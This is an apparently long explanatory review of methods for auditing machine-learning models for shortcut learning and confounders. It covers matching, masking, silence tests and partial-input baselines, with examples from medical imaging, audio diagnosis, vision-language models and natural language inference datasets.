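Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Some training collections took their positive and negative images from different sources, so the source almost perfectly predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) audited several such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The models ignored clinically significant signs and relied on features such as text markers, according to a summary by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three researchers worked.

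Researchers auditing models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays first tested them on new datasets, where performance dropped. To find out why, they used heatmaps that show which parts of an image most affect a prediction, generative models that alter images, and manual editing. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. Editing provides stronger evidence than heatmaps because it shows whether the prediction changes when the suspected cue is changed and the lungs are left alone.

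Auditors can also examine a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate positive images from negative ones, the property is linked to the diagnosis. Sharpness and contrast were linked to the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method finds only properties that someone has built a detector for.

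### Matching on recorded variables

Testing a model at a new hospital changes many things at once, whereas matching keeps the hospital the same and changes which patients are in the test set. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied matching to a model trained on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The data included five patient variables, including age, pain and recent falls, and 14 variables about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority.

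Networks predicted each of these variables from the image better than chance, and they predicted the model of the scanner with an AUC of 1.00. They predicted fracture from the image with an AUC of 0.78. The hospital variables known when the image was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without the image.

The researchers then kept all 207 test images with fractures and chose a similar number of images without fractures in four different ways.

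| Variables on which the groups were matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than guessing. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so any remaining ability to recognise a fracture was small. Matching patients only on age and sex would not have revealed the problem.

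Networks may be able to detect hip fractures despite this result. Badgeley and colleagues reduced each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and kept only ten summary numbers describing the main ways the images varied. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. These steps could easily have removed a thin fracture line. The training set also had only 572 images with fractures.

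Badgeley and colleagues repeated the audit on a model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. That model first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution, cropping out the edges of the image, where markers often appear. The Australian data had fewer variables for matching patients, so an unrecorded confounder could have remained. But a confounder could account for such a high AUC by itself only if it separated fractured from unfractured hips almost perfectly.

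Matching can also be too strict. Suppose doctors mark a scan as a priority because the patient's leg looks broken. Matching on priority then selects healthy patients who resemble fracture patients, and accuracy may fall even for a model that uses only the bone.

Badgeley and colleagues also tested the risk raised earlier, that a doctor using a model that relies on age may count the same evidence twice. They simulated a doctor who combines the image model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The simulated doctor reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together and 0.79 for the patient variables alone.

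### What it means when a network can read an attribute

Auditors often train a network to predict a suspected confounder from the image. For example, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot see in an X-ray. AUCs were 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other collections. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

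The researchers then tried to find out which information the networks were using:

- **Other patient characteristics.** Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.
- **Location.** In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for almost the same accuracy as the whole image.
- **Detail.** Networks still predicted race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Some information remained even at 4 by 4 pixels.
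- **Equipment.** Accuracy stayed high when all the images came from a single type of machine or a single hospital location.

None of these explained the result. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing racial information from medical images may be impossible, and they recommend comparing a model's performance across racial groups instead.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported weaker results than the previous study. Networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not generalize well between institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders. The two studies used different kinds of images, so both results could be correct.

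Being able to predict race from a diagnostic network's representation does not show that the network uses race to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of" the ability to recognise race, though they acknowledge that they did not establish any new racial disparity in performance. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains that a probe may be able to read race from the representation even if the network's final layer gives that information no weight.

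For example, suppose a representation has two independent, normally distributed features, u and v, with equal variance. If the diagnosis depends only on u + v and race only on u − v, a probe can predict race perfectly from the same two features that determine the diagnosis. But u + v and u − v are independent, so the diagnosis is independent of race.

Glocker and colleagues therefore combine several checks. They resample the test set so that racial groups have similar ages and disease rates, and they examine whether the directions in the model's representation that separate sick from healthy patients also separate the groups. In two of the collections that Gichoya and colleagues had used, resampling removed part of the difference in error rates between groups, so that part came from the mix of patients in the test data rather than from how the model treated them.

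A successful prediction can wrongly suggest that the body contains a sign of the target. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer, with AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. There is no plausible way for a knee to show whether someone avoids refried beans, and the researchers traced the predictions to confounding variables that the images reveal. An above-chance score is therefore weak evidence for a new medical sign. The experiment does not show that a network trained to detect arthritis in the same X-rays would rely on the same confounders.

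Foundation models for pathology, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images and adapted to many tasks, also encode hospital signatures. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten of them in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre that had prepared the tissue, and biological features outweighed the centre's signature in only one, by a small margin. When classifiers built on the models mistook one cancer for another, they tended to confuse images from the same centre, which is evidence that the signature affected their predictions.

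### Covering the region that matters

A model that can diagnose lung disease without seeing the lungs must be using other information in the image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested for this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, with labels for five conditions. They trained separate networks on full images, images with the lungs blacked out, and images showing only the lungs. They made two versions of each mask, one following the outline of the lungs and one using a simple box.

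Networks trained and tested with a box covering the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the AUC was at least 0.85. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so these three facts do not fully explain the networks' results.

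This first test shows that useful information exists outside the lungs, but not that an ordinary network would use it. To test this, Sourget and colleagues took the network trained on full images and covered parts of the test images. For all five conditions, it did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. In the latter case, its performance on three conditions was close to chance or below it.

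Some of the information outside the mask may be medically relevant. An enlarged heart lies partly between the lungs, and fluid can collect just beyond their outline. A network that has never seen a masked image may also fail because the image differs from those it was trained on. Performance approached that on full images only after the researchers expanded the visible area well beyond the lungs. This result is consistent with either explanation, or with a shortcut near the lungs.

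The mask can introduce a cue of its own. In a second experiment, networks were trained to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors examine the optic disc. The AUC was 0.68 for full images and fell to 0.58 when the disc was covered, or 0.44 when it was covered with a box. Networks given only the disc reached 0.78. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of only one class, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network was evidently responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. With a box that hid the disc's outline, the AUC was 0.64.

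### When the confounder is inside the region

Masking cannot separate a confounder from the target if both occupy the same pixels. One example is photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four devices of the same model in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Each device left its own fingerprint through broken sensors, electrical noise or differences in laser energy.

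The researchers corrected the visible faults in images from two of the devices and then trained networks to identify the device.

| Visible area | AUC, many wavelengths | AUC, one wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 mm patch of tissue | 0.98 or higher | 0.89 |
| 3 × 3 mm patch of tissue | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The smallest patch covered about 1% of the image. Because the fingerprint extends through the tissue, no mask could remove it without also removing the evidence of disease.

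Bender and colleagues also showed that disease models use the fingerprint. They trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries to the limbs, and varied the correlation between disease and device. A network trained with a correlation of magnitude 0.5 (in balanced data, disease rates of 75% on one device and 25% on the other) tended to classify patients as ill on the first device and healthy on the second. Its performance fell steadily as the researchers weakened and then reversed the correlation in the test data. A network trained without the correlation performed about equally well throughout.

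Heatmaps gave a useful warning in the extreme cases. As the link grew stronger, the highlighted area moved from the tissue to the region above the skin, and with a perfect link it followed an arc of electrical noise. But a heatmap only shows which part of an image a network uses, not which features it uses there. A network could identify the device from a small patch of tissue, and its heatmap would then highlight tissue, as it would for a valid diagnostic model.

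*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) examines models that mark on surgical video where a surgeon can safely cut during gallbladder removal. In the training images, experienced surgeons usually have their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it. A model could therefore mark the area around an instrument as safe, wherever the instrument is. This would be most dangerous when an inexperienced surgeon has put the instrument in the wrong place.

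To test whether the model relied on the position of the surgical instrument, Protserov and colleagues searched short video clips for pairs of frames in which the instrument had moved but the background had barely changed, and compared the model's two predictions. Testing on images from a new hospital would not reveal this reliance, because the images already came from 136 institutions in 37 countries and surgeons everywhere hold their instruments where they intend to cut. Masking the instrument would also cover part of the tissue that the model has to judge. To test the effect of lighting, they brightened random parts of each image and measured how much of the predicted dangerous zone the model then classified as safe.

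The predictions changed in both tests. Pasting pictures of instruments at random positions during training made predictions more consistent by 4 percentage points on average, and by 9 points in the worst cases. When the simulated light fell on the predicted safe zone, up to 5% of the pixels that the model had marked as dangerous changed to safe. Training with random lighting reduced this to 1.5%. Neither training change reduced accuracy on the original images. The tests measure only consistency, so a model that made the same mistake in both frames would get a perfect score.

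### Combining many detectors

Because each test can miss some shortcuts, an auditor might run several and count how many detect one. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detection methods that need only a model's representations and labels for the target and the suspected confounder. The researchers first used artificial data, where they knew whether a shortcut was present. Three of the methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none.

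The false alarms disappeared when at least 7 of the 12 methods that could run on this data had to agree. But this threshold would miss weak shortcuts, since only 5 methods responded to the weakest one, including the 3 that always respond. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex, depending on the model. Without the 3 that always respond, 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did.

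Agreement between detectors would not show whether a model uses the attribute. Cajas and colleagues define a shortcut as information about an attribute A that remains in the representation E once the label Y is known, or I(E; A | Y) > 0. The example with u and v meets this definition, even though the diagnosis in that example is unrelated to race.

### Backgrounds, viewpoints and dataset signatures

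Ordinary photographs contain confounders similar to those deliberately added to the Waterbirds test. In most photo collections, for example, cows stand on grass. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects in ImageNet photographs from their backgrounds and recombined them. Networks could often name the object from the background alone. With the most misleading background for each object, they misclassified up to 87.5% of the images whose objects they could otherwise recognise. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

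Viewpoint is harder to test because researchers can't cut it out of a photograph and paste in another. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) therefore built *ObjectNet* by asking people to photograph household objects at home from assigned angles and in assigned rooms, which broke the usual links between an object and its setting. Existing networks' performance dropped by 40% to 45%. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar views that would be difficult even for a network that didn't rely on shortcuts.

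In object recognition, networks can also learn to tell which dataset a picture came from, much as they can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large, varied image collections a picture came from. It was right for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33% for guessing. As with race, the test shows that this information is available, but not that any particular classifier uses it.

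### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures can ignore the image, because the wording of a question may suggest the answer. The simplest audit is to ask the question without the picture. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini Pro correctly answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a test of college-level problems with images, when it was given no images. Some of those questions can be answered without the image, and others may have been in the model's training data. The result therefore points to a weakness in the test as well as in the model. A score on such a test means little unless the developer also reports the score without images.

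Background cues still misled models that did use the picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading association from real mistakes by GPT-4o. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the resulting multiple-choice questions correctly. Training on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of association absent from the training examples. The questions came from one model's errors, so the low scores do not represent performance on ordinary pictures. The leading models of late 2026 are also newer than any in either study.

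## Audits of trained audio models

A recording of someone speaking carries many possible confounders, including traces of the microphone, the room and the file compression, and the speaker's pauses, age, accent and assigned task. An auditor can black out the lungs in an X-ray, but most of these confounders share the same moments and frequencies as the voice. For a short stretch of sound, the strength of the recording at frequency f is roughly

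recording(f) = voice(f) × room(f) × microphone(f) + noise(f).

The room and the microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others in every word. A recording may be weak at high frequencies because of the voice or the microphone, and it contains only the product of the voice's spectrum and the microphone's frequency response.

Age and accent are part of the voice. Ageing changes a voice's pitch and makes it less regular, and researchers use the same changes as signs of disease. Two common measures of irregularity are shimmer and jitter, which are small variations in loudness and pitch, respectively, from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. *Listening to the Mind*, a review of vocal signs of illness, reports that shimmer varies with the microphone and the room, while jitter is more stable.

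The speaker's task matters too. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (2026) examined 70 speech measures and found that 29 pointed in opposite directions when people described a picture and when they spoke more freely.

### COVID-19 from a spoken sentence

By July 2022, researchers had published 93 papers suggesting that audio could reveal COVID-19, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested the idea for the UK government. They collected recordings from 67,842 adults with PCR results, 23,514 of them positive. Each person read out a sentence, breathed out sharply three times and coughed on purpose. The researchers fixed their analysis plan and their training and test sets in advance, so they could not pick a favourable split after seeing the results.

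The best of their three models was a network pretrained on about two million audio clips, and it did best on the sentence.

| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.846 |
| Regions, ethnic groups and first languages held out of training | 0.800 |
| People who joined after November 2021 | 0.818 |
| Matched | 0.619 |
| Matched, people who joined after November 2021 | 0.621 |

The main matched set paired each of 907 infected people with an uninfected person of the same gender, ten-year age band and recruitment channel, who had given the same answers about asthma and symptoms such as cough and sore throat. The model for the random split had its own training set, while the other four rows describe a single model, so the fall from 0.800 to 0.619 is the cleaner measure of what matching removed. Testing on new regions or later dates did not expose the problem, because those recordings came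 from the same recruitment process. Training on matched data raised the AUC on the main matched set only to 0.635.

### How recruitment tied symptoms to infection

Participants came through the national Test and Trace service and REACT, a survey of randomly chosen people in England. Test and Trace mostly tested people because they had symptoms, so infected people who felt well rarely entered the dataset. REACT tested people on dates that did not depend on how they felt, and it supplied a higher proportion of uninfected people. Enrolment therefore depended on both infection and symptoms, a selection effect like those described earlier. COVID-19 causes coughs, but selection made the link between symptoms and infection much stronger in the dataset than in the population.

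| | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | Correlation | AUC of symptoms alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population (illustrative) | 65% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| People who enrolled | 96% | 27% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Matched test set | 93% | 93% | 0 | 0.50 |

The correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.66 partly because about 35% of the people who enrolled were infected, compared with 2% in the illustrative population. A correlation between two yes-or-no variables grows as the groups become more equal in size. If symptom rates had stayed at 65% among infected people and 20% among uninfected people, the correlation would still have risen to about 0.45. The AUC does not depend on the share of infected people, so its rise from 0.73 to 0.85 is a better measure of the effect of selection by symptoms.

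A single yes-or-no answer about symptoms thus predicted infection about as well as the best audio model did on the random split. A model that only recognised whether people sounded ill could have reached about the same score.

Matching on symptoms also removes a real effect of the infection, which would be a mistake if the aim were to detect COVID-19 by any means. Coppock and colleagues did it deliberately because they wanted to know whether the voice contains a sign of infection that people cannot notice themselves. A questionnaire measures symptoms more directly than a microphone does.

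### What audio added to a questionnaire

To estimate practical value, the researchers chose test participants to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 |
| Symptoms and personal details such as age | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

Audio alone did slightly worse than the questionnaire, and hardly better than the AUC of 0.73 expected from knowing only whether a person had any symptoms. But adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.03, so the model correctly ranked about 3 more of every 100 pairs of one infected and one uninfected person. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰). The "no evidence" in the paper's title therefore fits the use of audio in place of the questionnaire better than its use alongside it.

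The gain does not show that the model detected an otherwise unnoticeable sign of COVID-19. The questionnaire recorded whether someone had a cough, but the audio may also reveal how bad it was. Some people may not have reported all their symptoms, and recording conditions may have differed between the groups. The researchers balanced this test set by age, gender and symptoms, but do not list recruitment channel as a balanced variable. They also estimated how many infections each test would prevent, allowing for the harm of isolating people unnecessarily. Whether the questionnaire alone or the combination was better depended on the size of that harm and how common the infection was.

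### Looking for confounders that nobody measured

An AUC of 0.62 after matching could reflect a real sign of infection or an unmeasured confounder. Coppock and colleagues tried two ways to distinguish them.

The first check uses a model that should be too weak to recognise COVID-19. The researchers summarised each recording with a few numbers describing the main ways in which uninfected people's recordings vary, and trained a simple classifier on these numbers. With fewer than about 14 numbers, the classifier could not reliably tell coughing from laughing, which they considered easier than detecting COVID-19. They reasoned that any infections it identified must involve a confounder, and removed the recordings it classified correctly from the matched test set. On the remaining recordings, the main model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on infected and uninfected people) fell from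 about 0.60 to 0.51, close to guessing.

But the main model's performance could fall in the same way if both models were detecting a real sign of infection. Suppose infection makes most voices slightly hoarse, and both models respond to hoarseness. Removing the people the weak model classifies correctly leaves infected people who are not hoarse and uninfected people who are, so the main model fails on them too. The coughing test does not rule this out, because a classifier that confuses coughs with laughs might still detect hoarseness.

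The second method replaces each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. If a model relies on a sign found only in infected people, its AUC should fall to 0.5. The AUC of a simpler model fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and the researchers interpret the remaining 0.05 as a hint of unmeasured confounding. However, a real sign of COVID-19 can also occur in other illnesses. The most similar uninfected person may be hoarse from a cold, which would keep the AUC above 0.5 without any confounder. The replacement also doesn't match the original recording exactly, so the AUC could fall even if the model relied entirely on background noise. Coppock and colleagues call the results of both methods inconclusive.

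### Diagnoses from silence

Background noise continues when nobody is speaking, so an auditor can test for it by giving a model only the pauses. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, did this with the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.)

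| Recordings | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin recordings of the same task | 81.0% | 57.3% |

The figures are accuracies. The researchers joined the silent segments together and did not tell the model how long each pause was, so it was probably responding to the background noise. After noise removal, the silence seems to have contained almost nothing useful, since the model was right about as often as one that always diagnosed Alzheimer's, which about 63% of the Pitt participants had. In another test, a model trained only on participants' speech still diagnosed 83.1% of the recordings correctly when given only the interviewer's voice.

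In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) repeated the silence test on five other clinical collections. The scores below are weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect).

| Prediction | Speakers | First second | Non-speech only | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
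| Parkinson's, smartphone recordings | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Parkinson's, Spanish speakers | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The result for recording site shows directly that a model can identify a recording's location from its background sound. The evidence on the diagnoses is more mixed. Speech clearly helped in the smartphone recordings. In the dysarthria collection, the test set had only about three speakers, so the scores are very uncertain. Equal scores on silence and speech can also mean that a model learned little from either. With a different set of features, the depression scores on the original recordings were 0.66 to 0.67, about what a model would get by labeling everyone "not depressed".

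The dysarthria model relied mainly on loudness, which depends on the microphone's settings and its distance from the speaker. Equalising the volume did not help; the score on non-speech segments was still 0.92. Jouaiti and Ma did not identify the remaining cues.

Cutting out all silence would remove this noise but could also remove evidence of dementia. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) reports that including silence raised the AUC by 10–15% in two-class tasks, probably because long pauses reflect hesitation and trouble finding words. But *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* reports that people at risk were silent for a larger share of the time in three datasets and a smaller share in a fourth.

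The state-space study also found a significant amount of information about dementia in the interviewer's voice, which fits earlier evidence that interviewers unconsciously treat impaired people differently. A model that relies on this information is partly detecting the interviewer's impression of the patient.

### Two cases in which a signal survived

Parkinson's disease mostly affects older people, while healthy volunteers are often younger. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, 2026) reports an average age gap of 27.5 years between patients and controls in Bridge2AI, a public collection of voice recordings.

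| People tested | Number | AUC, age alone | AUC, audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 252 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Ages 60–80 | 129 | 0.568 | 0.787 |
| Ages 60–80, United States only | 84 | not reported | 0.726 |
| The same, matched on age and sex | 56 | 0.504 | 0.760 |

On the full group, a model given only a person's age did at least as well as a network with 86 million parameters. But the network kept much of its accuracy when age was no longer predictive. A new network trained only on people aged 60 to 80 had a similar AUC of 0.798, so the result does not depend on what the first network had learned from the age gap.

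The restriction to the United States matters because all 62 Canadian participants in the comparison had Parkinson's, so a model could use traces of the Canadian recording sites to predict the disease. Shukla and colleagues consider the AUC of 0.726 their least confounded estimate, although differences among the American sites and their microphones could still contribute. Using every available speaking task instead of eight selected ones raised the AUC to 0.942, probably because the tasks a person had completed revealed their age or condition. The network's AUC fell to 0.618 when it received the same people's recordings processed with different software.

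Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, studied recordings of a held vowel from people with and without chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. The dataset's creators had reported almost identical average ages for patients and controls, but patients were 7.7 years older on average when each person was counted once. The published averages had probably counted each recording instead, and one 80-year-old control had made 306 of the 1,246 recordings.

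A voice gives clues to the speaker's age even when age is not an input, so Kafentzis and Arvaniti tested their models on pairs of patients and controls no more than two years apart in age. On these pairs, age alone had an AUC of 0.51, while a model using only sound reached 0.717. Each test had only about 24 pairs, and the sound model's 95% interval was 0.55 to 0.86. Models that also received age as an input did worse, at 0.53 to 0.68. The researchers conclude that these models had learned less from the sound, although the age input may also have added noise at test time because it was uninformative.

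Participants used their own phones, so the microphone or the room could still explain the result. Measures of jitter were among the best individual predictors, and *Listening to the Mind* reports that jitter is fairly stable across microphones. That makes the microphone a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

A weaker test is to shuffle the voice features among participants. In a Japanese study, *Developing and testing AI-based voice biomarker models to detect cognitive impairment*, this reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.65. The drop shows that the model used the voice features, but those features may also reflect age or recording conditions.

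### The length of silence in fake speech

In dementia recordings, the length of a pause can be evidence and the noise within it a confounder, but in fake-speech detection these roles can be reversed. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) points out that a speech generator is unlikely to imitate background noise perfectly, so the sound of a silence can be a legitimate clue. Silence length is a confounder in ASVspoof 2019, a standard test collection, because the real recordings have much longer silences at the start and end than the fake ones.

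Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured a median opening silence of 0.77 seconds in real recordings and 0.05 seconds in fake ones. A simple classifier given only the lengths of the opening and closing silences had an equal error rate of 18.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a detector misclassifies the same share of real recordings as fake ones.

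They then trained classifiers on the internal features of WavLM, a pretrained speech model, with and without these silences. The table shows one typical configuration. In-the-Wild is a separate collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, which the researchers used only for testing.

| Training audio | Test audio | Error, ASVspoof | Error, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.5% | 18.3% |
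| Original | Trimmed | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

Across all layers of WavLM, trimming only the ASVspoof test recordings raised the error by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. The error changed much less for classifiers trained on trimmed audio. On In-the-Wild, the silence-length classifier did no better than guessing, because the fake recordings in that dataset had longer opening silences than the real ones (a median of 0.24 seconds, against zero). Training and testing on trimmed audio reduced the error for most layers, though in the configuration shown the improvement is within the uncertainty due to the small number of speakers.

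These silences are separate from the speech in time, unlike the effect of a microphone, so a developer can easily remove them. The developer still has to judge where to cut, and Elabid and Arar warn that stricter thresholds may also remove quiet speech.

### Recording sites in wildlife research

Researchers who want to recognise individual animals by their calls often record each one in its own territory. A classifier can then identify the animal by the sound of a nearby stream or road instead of its call. In *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals*, Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2018) propose altering the dataset to test for such confounds and reduce their effect. Their approach works with any classifier.

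Researchers can also put all recordings from one source entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. *Machine learning in acoustics* (2019) compares splits by encounter with the animals, by preamplifier (the device that boosts the microphone's signal) and by recording site for classifying marine mammal calls. Splitting by encounter avoids testing a model on another part of a recording it was trained on, but the training and test data may still share equipment and background noise. Splitting by site removes that overlap too, if researchers have recorded each species at more than one site.

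## Audits of text classifiers and language models

An auditor cannot cover or cut out a sentence's style separately, because the words that show its topic, tone, author and source also carry its meaning. The language models that wrote the artificial documents in *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for bibliographic tasks, kept repeating the name of the topic, which revealed the label. Telling the models to develop the subject without those words reduced the leak from 82.2% to 4.4% with one model and from 61.5% to 23.1% with another, but it also lowered the documents' coverage of their topics by 11.7 percentage points.

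Auditors of text models therefore often leave the wording unchanged. Instead, they withhold part of the input, change which sources are paired with which labels, or move a cue and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Answering with half the input

The best-known test of this kind comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write three new sentences (hypotheses), one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

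Two teams trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reached 52% to 54% accuracy on MNLI and 67% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets, and on six their classifier did better than always giving the most common label. On one of them, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that read both sentences.

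The cues came from the workers' habits. To write a true sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a possibly true sentence they added a purpose or an adjective, and for a false one they used a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, because the sample true sentence contained "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words that later predicted the label.

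Deleting the easy examples does not solve the problem. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two classes and becomes a cue against contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

Using language models in place of workers made the cues stronger. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the original SNLI instructions. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a caption about some other activity.

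### What partial-input success proves

A high score on half the input proves that the half contains information about the label, but not that a model given the whole input relies on that information. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this with 600 examples that a cue-based model had answered correctly. They rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, and left the sentence with the cue as it was. A model that ignored the context would repeat its old answer and be wrong nearly every time. RoBERTa, trained on the original data, was right at least 75% of the time for every type of label change except from possibly true to definitely true, where it was right 42% of the time.

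*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later extended the test to more tasks and found that some models trained on full inputs do rely on partial cues, depending on the task and the data. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced the premises with uninformative ones. RoBERTa then scored 23.3 points higher on hypotheses with known cues than on hypotheses without them, and it did worse than guessing on those without. A model that uses clear premises can evidently still rely on cues when the premise is uninformative.

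A low score on half the input also doesn't show that a dataset is free of confounders. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) encoded the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. Neither word alone identified the label, so classifiers that read only one sentence did no better than chance, but a model that read both could use the pair to score 100% without understanding either sentence.

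A further difficulty is that recent language models can sometimes work out the missing part of an input. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a school science test. Some successes relied on shallow cues. When the missing question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other choices belonged in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the correct answer.

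More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question in their written reasoning. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but it suggests that a partial-input score now reflects both faults in the test and skills the test is meant to measure.

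### Depression detected from the interviewer's questions

DAIC-WOZ is a collection of 189 interviews used to train depression detectors. The interviewer, Ellie, is an animated character whose human operator chose from 191 fixed prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (*DAIC-WOZ*, 2024) trained one set of models on the participants' words and another on Ellie's. A version of BERT for long documents had an F1 score of 0.72 when trained on the participants' words and 0.84 when trained on Ellie's.

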